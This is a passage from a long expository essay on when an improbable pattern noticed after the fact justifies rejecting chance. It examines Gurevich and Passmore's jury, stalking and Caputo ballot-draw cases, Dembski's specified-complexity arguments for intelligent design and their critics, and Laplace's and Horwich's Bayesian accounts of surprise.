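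The jury case is also invented. A prosecutor is questioning 50 prospective jurors for the trial of a man called Thomas. They are supposed to be a random selection from about a million adults. She notices that some of them are unusually well informed, and discovers that seven belong to a Facebook group of about 100 people, the only such group to have discussed the case.

The model has one sort for all possible pools of 50 jurors and another for the members of the Facebook group. Its only relation, In(m, p), holds when member m is in pool p. The focal event is that at least two members are in the pool:

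∃m₁∃m₂(m₁ ≠ m₂ ∧ In(m₁, p) ∧ In(m₂, p))

There are 1,225 ways to choose two of the 50 places in the pool. The probability that members of the group fill two particular places is 100/1,000,000 × 99/999,999, or about 9.9 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying these two numbers gives a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the focal event. The probability of seven or more members is far smaller, about 8 × 10⁻²¹.

Gurevich and Passmore settle for two members, so their case depends heavily on the group's connection with Thomas. Suppose that the million adults also belong to 100,000 choirs, sports clubs and other groups of 100 people. A random pool would include two or more members from an average of 1.2 of these groups, so two jurors from the same choir would not count against randomness. But the expected number of groups with seven or more members in the pool would be only 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Seven jurors from one choir would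 therefore be astonishing, even if nobody had thought of choirs beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that the seven joined the group before the draw, which Gurevich and Passmore don't specify. If people joined to read about the case after receiving a jury summons, a fair draw could have produced the same result. The number of members in the pool would then depend partly on the draw, so the model would not be independent of the trial.

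When Quisani asks who is guilty, Gurevich and Passmore reply that they don't claim to know and that their only goal is to discredit the null hypothesis, "no more no less". In this case, the null hypothesis is that all pools of 50 are equally probable. An innocent fault in the selection procedure would also make it false.

### Five meetings in ten nights

In the third case, Alice believes that her unstable former boyfriend Chris is stalking her, because she keeps seeing him in restaurants. Her partner Bob doubts that this would convince the authorities, since Alice and Chris used to live together and may like the same places. He proposes that on each of the next ten nights the couple pick a restaurant at random from the 100 or more reasonable ones within walking distance, never the same one twice. Chris turns up on five of those nights.

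The null hypothesis is a family of distributions in which meetings on different nights are independent and the probability of a meeting on any night is at most 1/100, because Chris might be at none of the restaurants. The model has one sort for the ten nights, another for all possible outcomes, and a relation R(f, n) that holds when the couple meet Chris on night n in outcome f. The focal event is that they meet him on at least two nights, and its probability is at most 0.0043.

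The independence assumption is not quite right, because the couple never return to a restaurant, but the error is small. There are 45 pairs of nights, and the probability of meeting Chris on both nights of a given pair is at most 1/100 × 1/99. So if his choices don't depend on theirs, the probability of two or more meetings is at most about 0.0045, whichever restaurants he visits.

Random selection matters much more because it makes Chris's tastes irrelevant, since the restaurants he favours are no more likely than others to come up. If the couple had picked restaurants on a whim, shared tastes could have raised the probability of a meeting. If that probability were 1/10 per night instead of 1/100, the probability of five or more meetings would increase from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.0016.

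Quisani asks what happens if the agreed threshold is so low that the probability of two meetings is not negligible. Gurevich and Passmore answer that it would then be natural to use three meetings, which have a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. They can make this change only because they know that there were five. Had Chris appeared only twice, three meetings would not have occurred, and they would have had no case against chance. However, this use of hindsight does little harm if the investigator considers only events of the form "at least k meetings". Each of these contains the next, so she can report the probability of five or more as an ordinary p-value, which already allows for her choice of k. Bob's experiment also fixed in advance that the couple would count meetings.

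Quisani then complains that stating that there are k different elements takes a long definition, because its length grows with k². The obvious formula states that each pair of elements is different, and for five meetings it has 69 symbols. Gurevich and Passmore suggest a special quantifier meaning "there is another", which would cut this to 29. Ordinary first-order logic can also do it in 29 symbols, because "at least five meetings" is equivalent to "for any four nights, there is a meeting on some other night". Jaakkola, Kuusisto and Vilander (2024), in *Description Complexity of Unary Structures in First-Order Logic with Links to Entropy*, similarly prove that for structures whose only relations are properties of single elements, the obvious definitions of quadratic length can be replaced by linear ones. Quisani's complaint therefore applies to the obvious formula, but description complexity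 depends on the shortest one.

### The man with the golden arm

The fourth case is real, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985) sets out the facts. As clerk of Essex County, Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat, drew lots for the parties' places on the ballot. On August 13, 1984, he put two slips of paper, one for each main party, into capsules about three-quarters of an inch long, shook them in a box and drew one out. The Democrats won the top line, widely thought to be the best position, for the fortieth time in 41 draws. Several Republicans sued. One of them, Wildstein, recalls in *Ballot Draw Day* (2026) suspecting that Caputo had frozen a capsule or marked one with a fingernail.

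Neither side gave the court a figure for the odds. At the oral argument the judges suggested less than one in 50 billion, and the plaintiffs agreed. This matches the probability of Gurevich and Passmore's focal event, which is that the top line went to a non-Democrat at most once. At even odds, all 2⁴¹ possible records are equally likely. One has no exceptions and 41 have exactly one, so the probability is 42/2⁴¹, which is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 52 billion.

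The defence defined the trial differently. It counted only the years from 1968, when the law began to require capsules, and left out three years in which deputies made the draw. Caputo made the remaining 14 draws, and the Democrats won all of them. The probability of this is 2⁻¹⁴, or one in 16,384. That is still small, but it is more than three million times as large as the other figure and above Borel's threshold of one in a million. The procedure requires a well-defined trial, but here each side could give reasons for its own definition.

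The Supreme Court of New Jersey wrote that, given the odds, "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance", but it let the draw stand. The election was over, and nobody had produced evidence of fraud. The court recommended that future clerks assemble the capsules in full view, face the witnesses, remove any barrier between them and show both slips afterwards, but did not require it. Justice Clifford agreed with the result but would have made these safeguards compulsory. He wrote that suspicion fell on the system and not on Caputo, who had not conducted all 41 draws himself. According to Wildstein, Caputo later let his deputy make the draw, and the Democrats won again.

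The judges did roughly what Gurevich and Passmore recommend. They rejected the null hypothesis without deciding who or what had made it false. Gurevich and Passmore ask whether the evidence would have justified punishing Caputo, but they can't answer that question with their method.

### A missing upper limit

Gurevich and Passmore's null hypothesis for this case contains a mistake. They set the probability that a Democrat gets the top line in a given election equal to the fraction of Democrats on the ballot, and assume only that this fraction is always at least 0.4. But the more Democrats there are on the ballot, the less surprising it is that one gets the top line. The assumption therefore excludes the distributions that make Caputo's record most improbable and keeps those that make it likely.

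| Democratic share in every election | Probability of at most one exception in 41 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.6 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 |

The argument needs an upper limit instead. The probability stays below one in a million if the Democrats' share never exceeds about 0.66. Perhaps Gurevich and Passmore meant that the other parties' share was at least 0.4, which would limit the Democrats' to 0.6.

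The mistake is in the 2011 preprint, and Gurevich and Passmore repeat it in their manuscript for the version that *Studia Logica* published in 2012. That manuscript adds a requirement that the investigator state the null distributions explicitly. Gurevich and Passmore don't do this here, since they never give the actual shares. According to the court record, Caputo drew between two slips, so the odds were even no matter how many candidates each party had.

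### What the short definition contributes

The procedure requires a short definition, but Gurevich and Passmore never specify how short. Not counting brackets and commas, their formulas for the four focal events have 5, 15, 15 and 17 symbols. In his slides, Gurevich shortens the Caputo formula to five symbols by using a quantifier that means "there is at most one". If we instead added a constant for each election, we could write out Caputo's entire record in 204 symbols. The method doesn't determine where between 5 and 204 symbols a definition stops being short.

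They also don't correct for the other events that the investigator could have defined equally briefly. Applying the effective p-value of Bauwens and colleagues directly to these formulas gives a penalty that is much too large, because most strings of symbols are not formulas, and a great many formulas define the same event. If the language has 16 symbols, each takes four bits. The five-symbol lottery formula then takes 20 bits, and the penalty raises its p-value from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to about 6. Caputo's 17 symbols take 68 bits, but his record supplies fewer than 36 bits of evidence, so his case fails, as do the jury and stalking cases.

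The models allow a better correction. In the stalking model, no relation or constant distinguishes one night from another, so swapping night 3 and night 7 throughout would leave the structure unchanged. No formula can therefore be true of an outcome whose only meeting is on night 3 and false of one whose only meeting is on night 7. The outcomes fall into 11 kinds according to the number of meetings, from none to ten, and any definable event, however long its definition, consists of one or more entire kinds.

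Suppose the investigator looks at the outcome and then picks any definable event that contains it and has probability at most ε. The outcome's kind must also have probability at most ε. Since there are only 11 kinds, the probability of an outcome that lets her do this is at most 11ε. The same reasoning works in the other models. The lottery has four kinds of winner (relatives, friends, people who are both, and people who are neither), the jury pool has 51 kinds, and Caputo's record has 42.

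| Case | Focal event | Probability | Kinds of outcome | Corrected upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (assuming 60 tickets) | A close relative or friend wins | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Jury | At least two members of the group | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 51 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Stalking | At least two meetings | 0.0043 | 11 | 0.047 |
| Stalking | At least three meetings | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 | 0.0013 |
| Caputo (at even odds) | At most one exception | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 42 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

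This correction does not depend on the length of the formula. In these four models, the small vocabulary protects against hindsight because it leaves few events to choose from. This supports Gurevich and Passmore's advice to be frugal more than it supports their emphasis on short definitions.

A small vocabulary also hides patterns. If the top line had alternated perfectly between Democrats and others for 41 elections, anyone would have been suspicious. But the Caputo model includes no information about the order of the elections, so no formula can distinguish this record from a jumbled one with the same totals. If the investigator added a relation for "earlier than", she could define the alternating pattern. But she could also define the first election, the second and so on, and therefore every one of the 2⁴¹ possible records. The length of a definition would then matter again, and she would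 need to penalize longer ones.

### The freedom that remains

The correction covers an investigator's choice of event within a model, but not her choice of model. Gurevich and Passmore want her to know as little as possible about the outcome when she builds the model, but they knew all four outcomes when they built theirs. This may not have mattered much for Caputo, because he was a Democrat before he drew any lots, so a model that mentions his party is an obvious one. The plaintiffs could have come from any of New Jersey's 21 counties, each of which has a clerk who draws lots, but correcting for this raises the limit only to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The lottery case has less margin for such a correction. If the investigator could just as naturally have built 2,000 other models of the same size, with neighbours, colleagues or old schoolfriends in place of relatives and friends, her corrected figure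 would be close to 0.05.

She could also hide a complicated description behind a single name by naming a relation that holds only for people born in Donna's village in the year Donna was born. Only the requirement that the model be natural rules this out, and Gurevich and Passmore give no test for naturalness.

Quisani raises most of these points in the final discussion. He complains of the "annoying freedom" in choosing the threshold, the logic, the relevant background, the model and the focal event, and in deciding whether a definition is short enough. Gurevich and Passmore accept the complaint, but reply that this freedom is inherent in the problem. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't remove it, because the invariance theorem leaves a constant unspecified. They don't think theorists can solve the problem, but they expect experiment, trial and error, historical records and standardisation to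 reduce it gradually.

This is a reasonable answer, but it postpones the solution. A standard model would help because it would be fixed before the next dispute began. If lottery regulators agreed that a win by an organiser's close relative or friend should always prompt an inquiry, the next such win would fall under Cournot's principle itself, without the bridge principle. Shen agrees that a standard language for such arguments should be specific to its field and use the relations natural there, but in 2020 he knew of no serious attempt to create one. Gurevich and Passmore also suggest borrowing methods from the study of social networks. An investigator who doesn't know which people should have names in her model could choose them using a standard measure of how central each person is to the network. Otherwise, she might fit her choice to the outcome.

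Historical records could have helped define the suspicious event in Caputo's case. TIME's *The Magic Box* describes an earlier ballot draw in Jersey City, in which a deputy clerk pulled a card that gave the top place to Frank Hague's Democratic machine, which had won it every time but once for 36 years. An opposing candidate shouted "Fraud!", grabbed the box and held on to it until a prosecutor agreed to impound it. Anyone who remembered this when Caputo became clerk in 1961 could have described the suspicious event as "at most one exception" before his first draw.

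## Dembski's account of specification and its critics

Gurevich and Passmore took the Caputo case from a book by William Dembski. Dembski is a mathematician who defends intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. They discovered his work when their own was nearly finished, and at first thought he had anticipated it. Both accounts extend Cournot's principle to patterns noticed afterwards and rely on simple descriptions. But Gurevich and Passmore only try to reject a stated null hypothesis about one trial, while Dembski wants to rule out chance altogether and conclude that somebody designed the result.

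### Detachable patterns

Dembski compares a pattern to a target on a wall. Hitting a target that was already there takes skill, but anyone can shoot first and then paint a target around the arrow. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he tried to say when a pattern noticed after an event can count against chance as much as one specified beforehand. He called such a pattern "detachable" from the event.

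Fitelson, Stephens and Sober set out the book's conditions in their 1999 review, *How Not to Detect Design*. Let E be the observed event, H the chance hypothesis, I the background information of the person proposing the pattern, and D* the event that the pattern describes.

- **Conditional independence:** P(E | H & I) = P(E | H). If the chance hypothesis is true, the background information makes no difference to the probability of E. The same must hold for anything the person can generate from I.
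- **Tractability:** the person can use I to formulate the pattern with the resources she has.
- **Delimitation:** E entails D*, so the pattern fits what happened.

To reject chance, she must also show that D* is improbable enough under H.

In *Specification*, Dembski (2005) gives a sequence of 100 coin tosses that can illustrate these conditions. It has about as many heads as tails and includes seven tails in a row, a run that people inventing a "random" sequence usually avoid. But with tails written as 0 and heads as 1, the sequence lists the binary numbers of each length in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Knowing how to list binary numbers doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin, so this knowledge is conditionally independent of the tosses. Yet anyone who has it can write down a sequence that matches them.

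Dembski argued in 1998 that such a match calls the chance hypothesis H into question. If H is true, the side information I gives no knowledge about the outcome E, so a pattern derived from I shouldn't give any either, yet it describes E. Fitelson and colleagues answer that being able to produce a description is different from having evidence that it is true. Somebody who knows only that each of 41 tosses lands heads or tails could, with enough computing power, list every possible sequence. One of them would match the outcome, but she would have learned nothing about the coin. For 1,000 tosses the list would be too long to write, but only because her resources are limited.

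They also show that requiring conditional independence can prevent a bad hypothesis from being rejected. Suppose Smith has lung cancer, and somebody suggests that reading Ayn Rand helped cause it. Smith smoked for thirty years, which affects the probability of cancer whatever he read. The condition therefore fails, and Dembski's procedure cannot reject the suggestion, even if a study finds that smokers who read Rand get lung cancer no more often than other smokers.

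The conditions also ignore how many patterns the person could have proposed. Peirce found his remainders and prime factors by searching the five poets' ages at death. They still count as detachable, because they fit the ages and anyone can calculate them with ordinary arithmetic, which has no bearing on when poets die. Only a very low threshold for the probability of D* could exclude such patterns.

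Dembski proposed a very low probability threshold. He multiplied 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe by 10⁴⁵ possible changes per second and 10²⁵ seconds, and concluded that there could never be more than 10¹⁵⁰ acts of specifying an event. If each act picks out an event with a probability below 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵⁰, and does so independently of the outcome, the probability that any of these events happens is below one half. This argument is sound for patterns that people name in advance. But someone who has already seen the outcome can choose a pattern from a vast number of possible descriptions and announce it in a single act, so we need to count the possible descriptions instead of the acts. Dembski acknowledged in 2005 that his argument had "worked best for prespecifications", his term for patterns identified in advance, and added a correction for other patterns.

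### A penalty for equally simple patterns

In the 2005 paper, Dembski drops detachability as a separate requirement, because he thinks that a simple description guarantees conditional independence. He asks instead how many patterns are at least as simple as the one somebody noticed. If S is the person looking for patterns, φ_S(T) is the number of patterns that S can describe at least as simply as T, given her languages and background knowledge. The *specificity* of T is then

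−log₂[φ_S(T) · P(T|H)]

where P(T|H) is the probability, under the chance hypothesis, of the event that T describes. For 100 heads in a row, Dembski takes φ to be 2, since only 100 tails is comparably simple. The product is 2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which gives a specificity of 99 bits. For an irregular sequence, φ is about 10³⁰, because nearly every sequence is at least as easy to describe. The product is then about 1, and the specificity about zero.

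This is the correction that Shen applied to Borel's stars, with φ_S(T) as the number of patterns to allow for. The effective p-value uses 2^C(A) for the same purpose, but it counts short programs instead of patterns that a particular person can describe. Dembski's correction applies even if S took the pattern from the outcome, so the test doesn't depend on his claim about conditional independence. For a pattern named in advance, he sets φ to 1 because there is only one target.

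Dembski illustrates the formula with poker. "Single pair", "full house" and "royal flush" each have two words, so he assumes φ is about the same for all three. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, 1,098,240 have a single pair, 3,744 are full houses and 4 are royal flushes. A royal flush therefore has about 10 bits more specificity than a full house, which has about 8 bits more than a single pair. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" describes only one hand, so it is a quarter as probable as a royal flush. But it takes many more words, and Dembski argues that "royal flush" still has the higher specificity because the larger φ outweighs the smaller probability.

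Dembski doesn't calculate φ for these phrases, and the result depends heavily on how we count. Elsewhere in the paper he assumes a dictionary of 100,000 basic concepts, which allows about 10¹⁰ two-concept descriptions. We could apply this count to poker by treating each word as a concept. A poker player might instead start with the ten standard ranks of hand, then consider the 624 hands with four of a kind and a named fifth card.

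| Way of counting | φ for "royal flush" | Specificity (bits) | φ for "four aces and the king of diamonds" | Specificity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from a dictionary of 100,000 words | 10¹⁰ | −14 | 10³⁵ | −95 |
| Ranks of hand, then four of a kind with a named fifth card | 10 | 16 | 634 | 12 |

Both methods rank the royal flush first, as Dembski intended. But under the first method, a royal flush is no evidence against a fair shuffle, while under the second, its corrected probability is about 1 in 65,000. The player must choose a method before she sees the hand.

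### Observers and opportunities

Specificity corrects for the choice of pattern, but not for the number of people watching or the number of trials. Dembski therefore multiplies by M, the number of observers, and N, the number of opportunities each of them has. The result is what he calls context-dependent *specified complexity*:

−log₂[M · N · φ_S(T) · P(T|H)]

Dembski holds that we may eliminate the chance hypothesis if this value exceeds 1, that is, if the product inside the brackets is below one half.

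Dembski's example comes from *The Da Vinci Code*, whose heroes open a Swiss deposit box using the account number 1123581321, the start of the Fibonacci sequence. A random ten-digit number would match with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Dembski allows for 100 customers a day over 100 years, each making one attempt, or 3,650,000 attempts in all. The specified complexity then exceeds 1 if φ is below about 1,370. But he could also have counted the customers of every bank in Switzerland. Fitelson and colleagues made a similar complaint about the 1998 version, in which Dembski counted events of the same kind. They asked whether a lottery must have sold exactly 10,000 tickets, or had a winner with the same name, to be of the same kind as Jones's.

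To avoid this choice, Dembski replaces M · N with 10¹²⁰, the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of the maximum number of bit operations the observable universe could have performed. No real group of observers could need a larger correction. This version protects well against false alarms, but it can detect only events with a probability below 10⁻¹²⁰.

The context-dependent version is much less safe. Suppose one person watches one trial with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. She can distinguish only these four patterns, and the more probable ones are simpler to describe, so φ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Whatever happens, the product is 0.48 and the specified complexity is 1.06, so she would eliminate chance every time. She makes the same error that Levin's example exposed in the effective p-value, because she takes the level of simplicity from the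 pattern she happens to find. A much lower cut-off for the product would solve the problem in cases like this, and the factor of 10¹²⁰ more than compensates for the error.

### The bacterial flagellum

Dembski's most important case is the flagellum, a rotating filament that bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* use to swim. He describes it in four concepts, as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". His dictionary of 10⁵ basic concepts gives about 10²⁰ descriptions of four concepts or fewer, so he sets φ at 10²⁰. With the further factor of 10¹²⁰, the specified complexity exceeds 1 only if P(T|H) is below ½ × 10⁻¹⁴⁰. H is supposed to cover Darwinian evolution and every other material mechanism. Dembski admits that "the precise calculation of P(T|H) has yet to be done", but says initial estimates suggest it is low enough.

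The description and the probability also refer to different events. The four-concept phrase covers every rotary propeller that evolution might have produced, from any proteins and in any organism. For P(T|H), Dembski uses the probability of an evolutionary pathway to the particular structure found in *E. coli*. The correction is valid only if both factors concern the same event. The probability of getting some rotary propeller could be far higher than the probability of getting that particular one. Dembski himself insists on this point when he discusses Caputo, where he says that we need the probability of all records with at least as many Democrats, not of the one record that occurred.

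The initial estimates come from Dembski's *No Free Lunch* (2002), which Elsberry and Shallit examined in detail in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"* (2009). Dembski multiplies three probabilities: that the necessary proteins originate, that they come together in one place, and that they form the right configuration. To calculate the second, he treats the cell as containing 4,289 kinds of protein, all equally available everywhere. He also assumes, without giving evidence, that ten different proteins could serve in place of each component. Changing ten to eleven raises the probability by about eleven orders of magnitude, and at 22 it exceeds his old threshold of 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

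Elsberry and Shallit also found an arithmetical mistake. Dembski demonstrates part of his method on the text of the Gettysburg Address and gets about 10⁻²⁸⁸, but the correct value of his expression is about 10⁻²²³. They report that he acknowledged this more than three years after learning of it. A more serious problem is the hypothesis he tested, that the flagellum arose by random assembly of its proteins. No reputable biologist believes this, they write, so even a perfect calculation would eliminate only a hypothesis that nobody holds. Biologists have proposed stepwise evolutionary routes to the flagellum, and although these lack detail, Dembski's figures don't measure their probability.

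### Which chance hypothesis?

Elsberry and Shallit complain more generally that Dembski switches between probability distributions, sometimes calculating a probability from the process that produced an event and sometimes treating all conceivable outcomes as equally likely. One of his examples is a variation on the radio signal in the film *Contact*, in which blocks of 1s separated by 0s list the prime numbers from 2 to 89, with extra 1s to bring the length to 1,000 bits. He gives its probability as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. But if a source emits 1s and 0s independently in the proportions that occur in the sequence, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. If the source emits blocks whose lengths are randomly chosen primes below 100, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. Both are far above Dembski's bound of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Rejecting a fair coin doesn't eliminate these other sources, which must be tested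 separately.

They also question whether the sequence has a proper specification. A list of primes could have stopped anywhere, and our background knowledge gives no reason to stop at 89 and add 73 further 1s. The sequence printed in *No Free Lunch* also leaves out the prime 59, so it doesn't fit Dembski's own description. This omission is awkward for him because the book requires background knowledge to identify the pattern "explicitly and univocally". It would hardly matter under a penalty for description length, because "except 59" adds only a few dozen bits to a description of 1,000 bits.

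The 2005 formula also resolves another of their objections to the earlier account. "At most one Republican in 41 draws" describes Caputo's record. If a Republican had won the next draw, we could have changed the description to "at most two in 42", and we could keep revising it to fit any sequence of results. *No Free Lunch* gives no clear point at which the revisions must stop. The 2005 formula doesn't need one, because each additional Republican win we allow makes the described event more probable, and after enough of them the specified complexity falls below 1.

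### From one hypothesis to all of them

So far, the argument can at most reject a stated chance hypothesis. Dembski accepts that this isn't enough to infer design, since a die that fails a test of fairness may just be lopsided. He therefore calculates the specified complexity under every chance hypothesis that we have good reason to think could have been operating. If every value exceeds 1, he concludes that "design can no longer be denied". This second step depends on whether the list of hypotheses is complete, and isn't a calculation of probability.

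In his 1998 book, Dembski presented the inference as an "explanatory filter". An investigator first asks whether a regularity, such as a law of nature, explains the event, then whether chance does, and accepts design if both fail. Fitelson and colleagues object that this requires a kind of omniscience, because an investigator who has rejected every regularity she can think of need not conclude that no regularity explains the event. They would rather compare a specific design hypothesis with a specific chance hypothesis, without claiming to have considered all the others.

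Elsberry and Shallit illustrate the danger with the discovery of pulsars. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses from space that arrived every 1.337 seconds. At least once, astronomers tracked about 1,340 pulses over 30 minutes. Such even spacing is easy to describe and would be extraordinarily improbable if the pulses arrived at random times, so the astronomers could safely reject random arrival. They considered an intelligent source and named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". But they then found similar signals from other directions, and several separate civilisations seemed implausible. Astronomers now accept that pulsars are spinning neutron stars. Anyone who had inferred design after eliminating the processes known in 1967 would have been wrong, because those processes did not include the right one.

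A random process can also produce a pattern without anybody intending it. In another of Elsberry and Shallit's examples, a program starts with an empty string and repeatedly picks a 0 or a 1 at random and adds it to both ends. After 1,000 steps, it has produced a palindrome of 2,000 bits. The probability of getting a palindrome from 2,000 independent tosses of a fair coin is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. We would be right to reject the hypothesis that the string came from such tosses, since its second half copies the first in reverse, but the program still chose every bit in the first half at random.

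Dembski responds to such cases by looking for design further back. When the Fibonacci sequence appears in the arrangement of a plant's leaves, he compares the plant to a computer running a program and asks where the computer came from. He writes that if the natural nuclear reactors at Oklo, in Gabon, met his criterion, this would at worst indicate that they involved design after all. Elsberry and Shallit conclude that he has made his claim unfalsifiable. His response also undermines his reason for using the method, because if he counts every natural process that passes the test as designed, we can't tell from a positive result whether an unknown natural process was responsible.

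Dembski's main reply to the charge of omniscience is that unknown hypotheses have no force as evidence. We might always have overlooked one, he argues, but that possibility alone gives us no reason to think we have. He considers this an eliminative induction, which supports a conclusion by refuting its competitors, rather than an argument from ignorance. He cites the philosopher John Earman for the view that science can't do without such reasoning.

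A court needn't consider every imaginable explanation of Caputo's record before it doubts that the draws were fair. But an eliminative induction is only as strong as the case for thinking that its list of explanations to rule out is nearly complete. A ballot draw is simple, and people have long experience of how it can go wrong. For the flagellum, the list has to include evolutionary pathways that biologists are still working out, and Dembski hasn't calculated the probability of any of them.

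Critics have also asked how we could infer design without knowing anything about the designer's abilities or aims. Dembski replies that Elliott Sober, one of the 1999 reviewers, has conceded that archaeologists can recognise a tool without knowing its purpose. He adds that discovering aliens able to build living cells wouldn't change the biological facts, so it shouldn't make design a better explanation. Neither argument is strong. Archaeologists know a great deal about what people make and what weather does to stone. Learning that somebody was able to do a thing is ordinary evidence about who did it, even when the thing itself hasn't changed.

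Dembski replied to the three reviewers in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus. He argued that their comparative method also needs an event such as "at least as many Democrats", and so tacitly relies on specification. This criticizes their alternative, but it doesn't show that his own list of chance hypotheses is complete or answer the objections to his 1998 conditions, which he later simplified.

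One of the reviewers' objections is that Dembski's filter might attribute a series of events to design while attributing each event in the series to chance. This proves less than they thought, because any good test can give such results. A run of 1,000 heads is suspicious even though no single head in it is. The combination is awkward only for somebody who treats the rejection of a chance hypothesis as an explanation.

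### A better test, and the trial it needs

Devine (2018), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, proposes replacing Dembski's measure with randomness deficiency. He objects that Dembski's earlier definition gives 200 heads in a row the same information content as a jumble of 180 heads and 20 tails, because each exact sequence has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Randomness deficiency distinguishes the two, and Devine calculates it as about 192 bits for the 200 heads. Dembski's 2005 formula also distinguishes them, because "at least 180 heads" has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁹ and therefore a specificity of at most 109 bits, compared with 199 for "all heads".

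Devine's objection to the order of the filter is harder to answer. Dembski dismisses natural laws first and chance second, which leaves only design. Devine would eliminate chance first, which is easy because almost everything in the living world is highly ordered. A tree, for example, has a relatively short description because its cells are built on a common plan. The investigator then has to choose between natural laws and a design intervention, and Devine finds the natural explanations far more credible. The order matters because an elimination may not be final. A natural explanation may fail at first only because nobody has worked it out, and Devine's order keeps it in the comparison.

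However, a better measure of order doesn't supply a realistic null hypothesis. Randomness deficiency compares a string of bits with coin tosses, and no biologist thinks that organisms arose that way. Gurevich and Passmore's own objection centres on this problem. For the emergence of life, they can't say what the trial was, when it began or ended, what the possible outcomes were, or which distributions an investigator would have to reject. They add that on the creationist view there was no probabilistic trial at all. They think Dembski's attempt to rule out all chance is hopeless.

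### Later versions

Dembski and his colleagues have since brought the measure closer to algorithmic information theory. *Algorithmic specified complexity* is the improbability of an outcome in bits minus the length of the shortest program that produces it, given some background context. For coin tosses, this is the randomness deficiency that Devine asked for. With prefix complexity, the measure also avoids the fault in the four-outcome example. The second edition of *The Design Inference*, by Dembski and Winston Ewert (2023), also relies on description length.

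In 2018 the computer scientist George Montañez published a model that unites several of these measures. *“P Hacking” and natural selection*, a critical post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, finds no mathematical errors in his paper. According to the post, he begins with a specification function, which scores how well each outcome fits a pattern. He rescales the scores to add up to 1, forming an artificial probability distribution, and compares this with the distribution under the null hypothesis. If the specification function is chosen independently of the outcome, the ratio of the artificial probability to the null probability is an e-value.

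These versions largely answer the complaints about vague specifications and uncorrected choices, provided people fix the language and the context beforehand. They don't answer the complaints about the null hypothesis, because each still needs the probability of the outcome under every natural process that might have produced it. Montañez says that whoever proposes a process must supply that probability. The Panda's Thumb objects that biologists would need to know an organism's entire genetics, development and ecology, and the relevant features of its environment, while Montañez asks for no comparable calculation from those who propose design.

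The post also explains why it matters which process we test. Suppose somebody tests the hypothesis that all 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of a million-base genome are equally probable. They would reject it by an enormous margin if they tested the genome of a well-adapted organism. They would be right, but evolutionary theory also predicts that the sequences aren't equally probable. Natural selection is like p-hacking because it favours the successes among many variants, but it also builds on them in the next generation, so the improvements accumulate.

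## Whether eliminating chance needs a rival explanation

Gurevich and Passmore reject a null hypothesis without saying what else produced the outcome. Many philosophers and statisticians think this is a mistake. In their view, an outcome is suspicious only if some credible rival hypothesis makes it much more probable than chance does. Simplicity then matters only indirectly, because cheats, physical causes and designers tend to produce simple or meaningful outcomes. A two-tailed coin could produce a thousand tails, for example, but no likely trick would produce one particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails.

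### Laplace's letters

Pierre-Simon Laplace held a version of this view two centuries ago, alongside a different one. Vitányi quotes both from Laplace's *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Laplace first observed that we sort possible events into classes and find an event extraordinary if its class is very small. A hundred heads in a row seems extraordinary because irregular sequences vastly outnumber those that follow an easily grasped rule. This is the idea behind the counting theorem.

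Laplace then imagined finding letters on a table in the order "Constantinople". We don't attribute this to chance, even though the arrangement is as possible as any other. We would suspect nothing if no language used the word, but because people do use it, Laplace thought it "incomparably more probable" that somebody had arranged the letters.

Fourteen letters picked at random from an alphabet of 26 spell "Constantinople" with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰. Suppose a person laying out a word would choose this one once in 100,000 times. The arrangement is then about 6 × 10¹⁴ times more probable if a person made it. A particular meaningless string of 14 letters is just as improbable under chance, but hardly anyone would lay it out on purpose.

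### Surprise and its rivals

Bayes' theorem makes Laplace's comparison exact. If H is the chance hypothesis, R is a rival and E is the outcome, then

P(R|E) / P(H|E) = [P(E|R) / P(E|H)] × [P(R) / P(H)]

The last factor is the *prior odds*, the odds on the rival before anyone saw the outcome. The factor before it is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the outcome is under the rival than under chance. Their product is the odds on the rival after someone has seen the outcome.

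Paul Horwich used this framework to explain surprise in *Probability and Evidence* (2016, first published in 1982). He pointed out that an event can be surprising without contradicting anything we were actively expecting. The moon's explosion, for example, would astonish people who had never considered the possibility. As Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) summarises the theory, a surprising event is improbable given what we believe, but more probable under alternative assumptions that are not themselves extremely improbable. A hundred heads in a row is surprising because the coin might have two heads. We have no comparable alternative for an irregular sequence, so we still believe the coin is fair.

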